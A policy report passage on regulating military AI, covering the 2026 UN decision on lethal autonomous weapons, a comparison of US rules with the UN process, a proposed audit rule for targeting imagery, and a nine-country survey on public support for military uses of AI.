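On 21 November 2026, a conference on the convention gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement"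 and said a binding instrument was still possible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but the Geneva conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. CNA reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

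UN work on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons has hardly gone beyond discussion. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* describes a 2024 draft resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on these other areas. A committee approved it by 165 votes to two. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to five to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about his findings. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution, though the United States had not opposed the 2024 draft in committee.

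| Use | US rules | UN process |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Senior review, testing and legal checks | Two years of work on an instrument that may not be binding |
| Terminal guidance | Testing and legal checks, usually no senior review | Probably outside the main talks if a person picks the target |
| Targeting support | A commander approves each strike, but the software avoids the senior review for autonomous weapons | Informal exchanges |
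| Support functions | Security approval and limits on classified data | Informal exchanges |

The rules therefore fit the invented month poorly. The strictest ones apply to a kind of weapon that armed forces rarely use, if they use it at all, while the software behind most of the expected deaths has no comparable review. This is partly reasonable, because a person can still reject a bad target proposal, but how much protection that gives depends on how thoroughly the person has time to check it.

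The laws of war apply to every attack, whatever targeting software the planners used. UN investigators relied on these laws when they found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the status of the school in Minab. The laws govern how an attack is conducted, but each country decides how to design its software. They don't set a maximum age for satellite images or a minimum number of people to review 1,000 proposed targets.

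A national rule could fill part of this gap by requiring, for example, a recent image of every building on a target list and a record of who examined the image and for how long. Independent auditors could then recheck a random sample after each campaign. Commanders would object that a fixed requirement could let a mobile launcher escape. That objection is fair for a target that may fire within minutes, but much weaker for a building that has been on a list for years.

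### Public support in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so 4 is the midpoint. The last column below is the simple average of the nine national results.

| Use of AI | UK | US | China | All nine countries |
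|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggest attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

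Support falls as the uses become more lethal, and it falls most when no person is involved. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average was below the midpoint only in Britain. The survey also covered Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Taiwan.

More surprisingly, average support drops by only 0.22 points between analysing images to find supply routes and identifying targets for air strikes, compared with 0.41 points between suggesting attacks and attacking without human intervention. Much like the rules, respondents accept AI that supports targeting and are more uneasy about AI that attacks without human intervention. A government that wanted to regulate targeting software more strictly could not count on much public pressure to do so.

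Answers to another question seem to contradict these ratings. Germans agreed strongly (6.17 out of 7) that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet they gave the autonomous system 4.15. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the survey described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" and did not mention people dying. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with moral objections would have opposed an offensive weapon more strongly.

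Those moral objections predicted lower support for the autonomous system but had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses. The best predictor of overall support was whether respondents thought AI was good for society, followed by how willing they were to accept military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may believe that their country can't safely go without a dangerous technology that its rivals have, but the survey cannot confirm this.

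In France, 28.5% of survey respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have much more direct experience of these weapons.

Almost all the interviews took place before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Most respondents therefore gave their views on AI-selected targets before the strike on the school in Minab.
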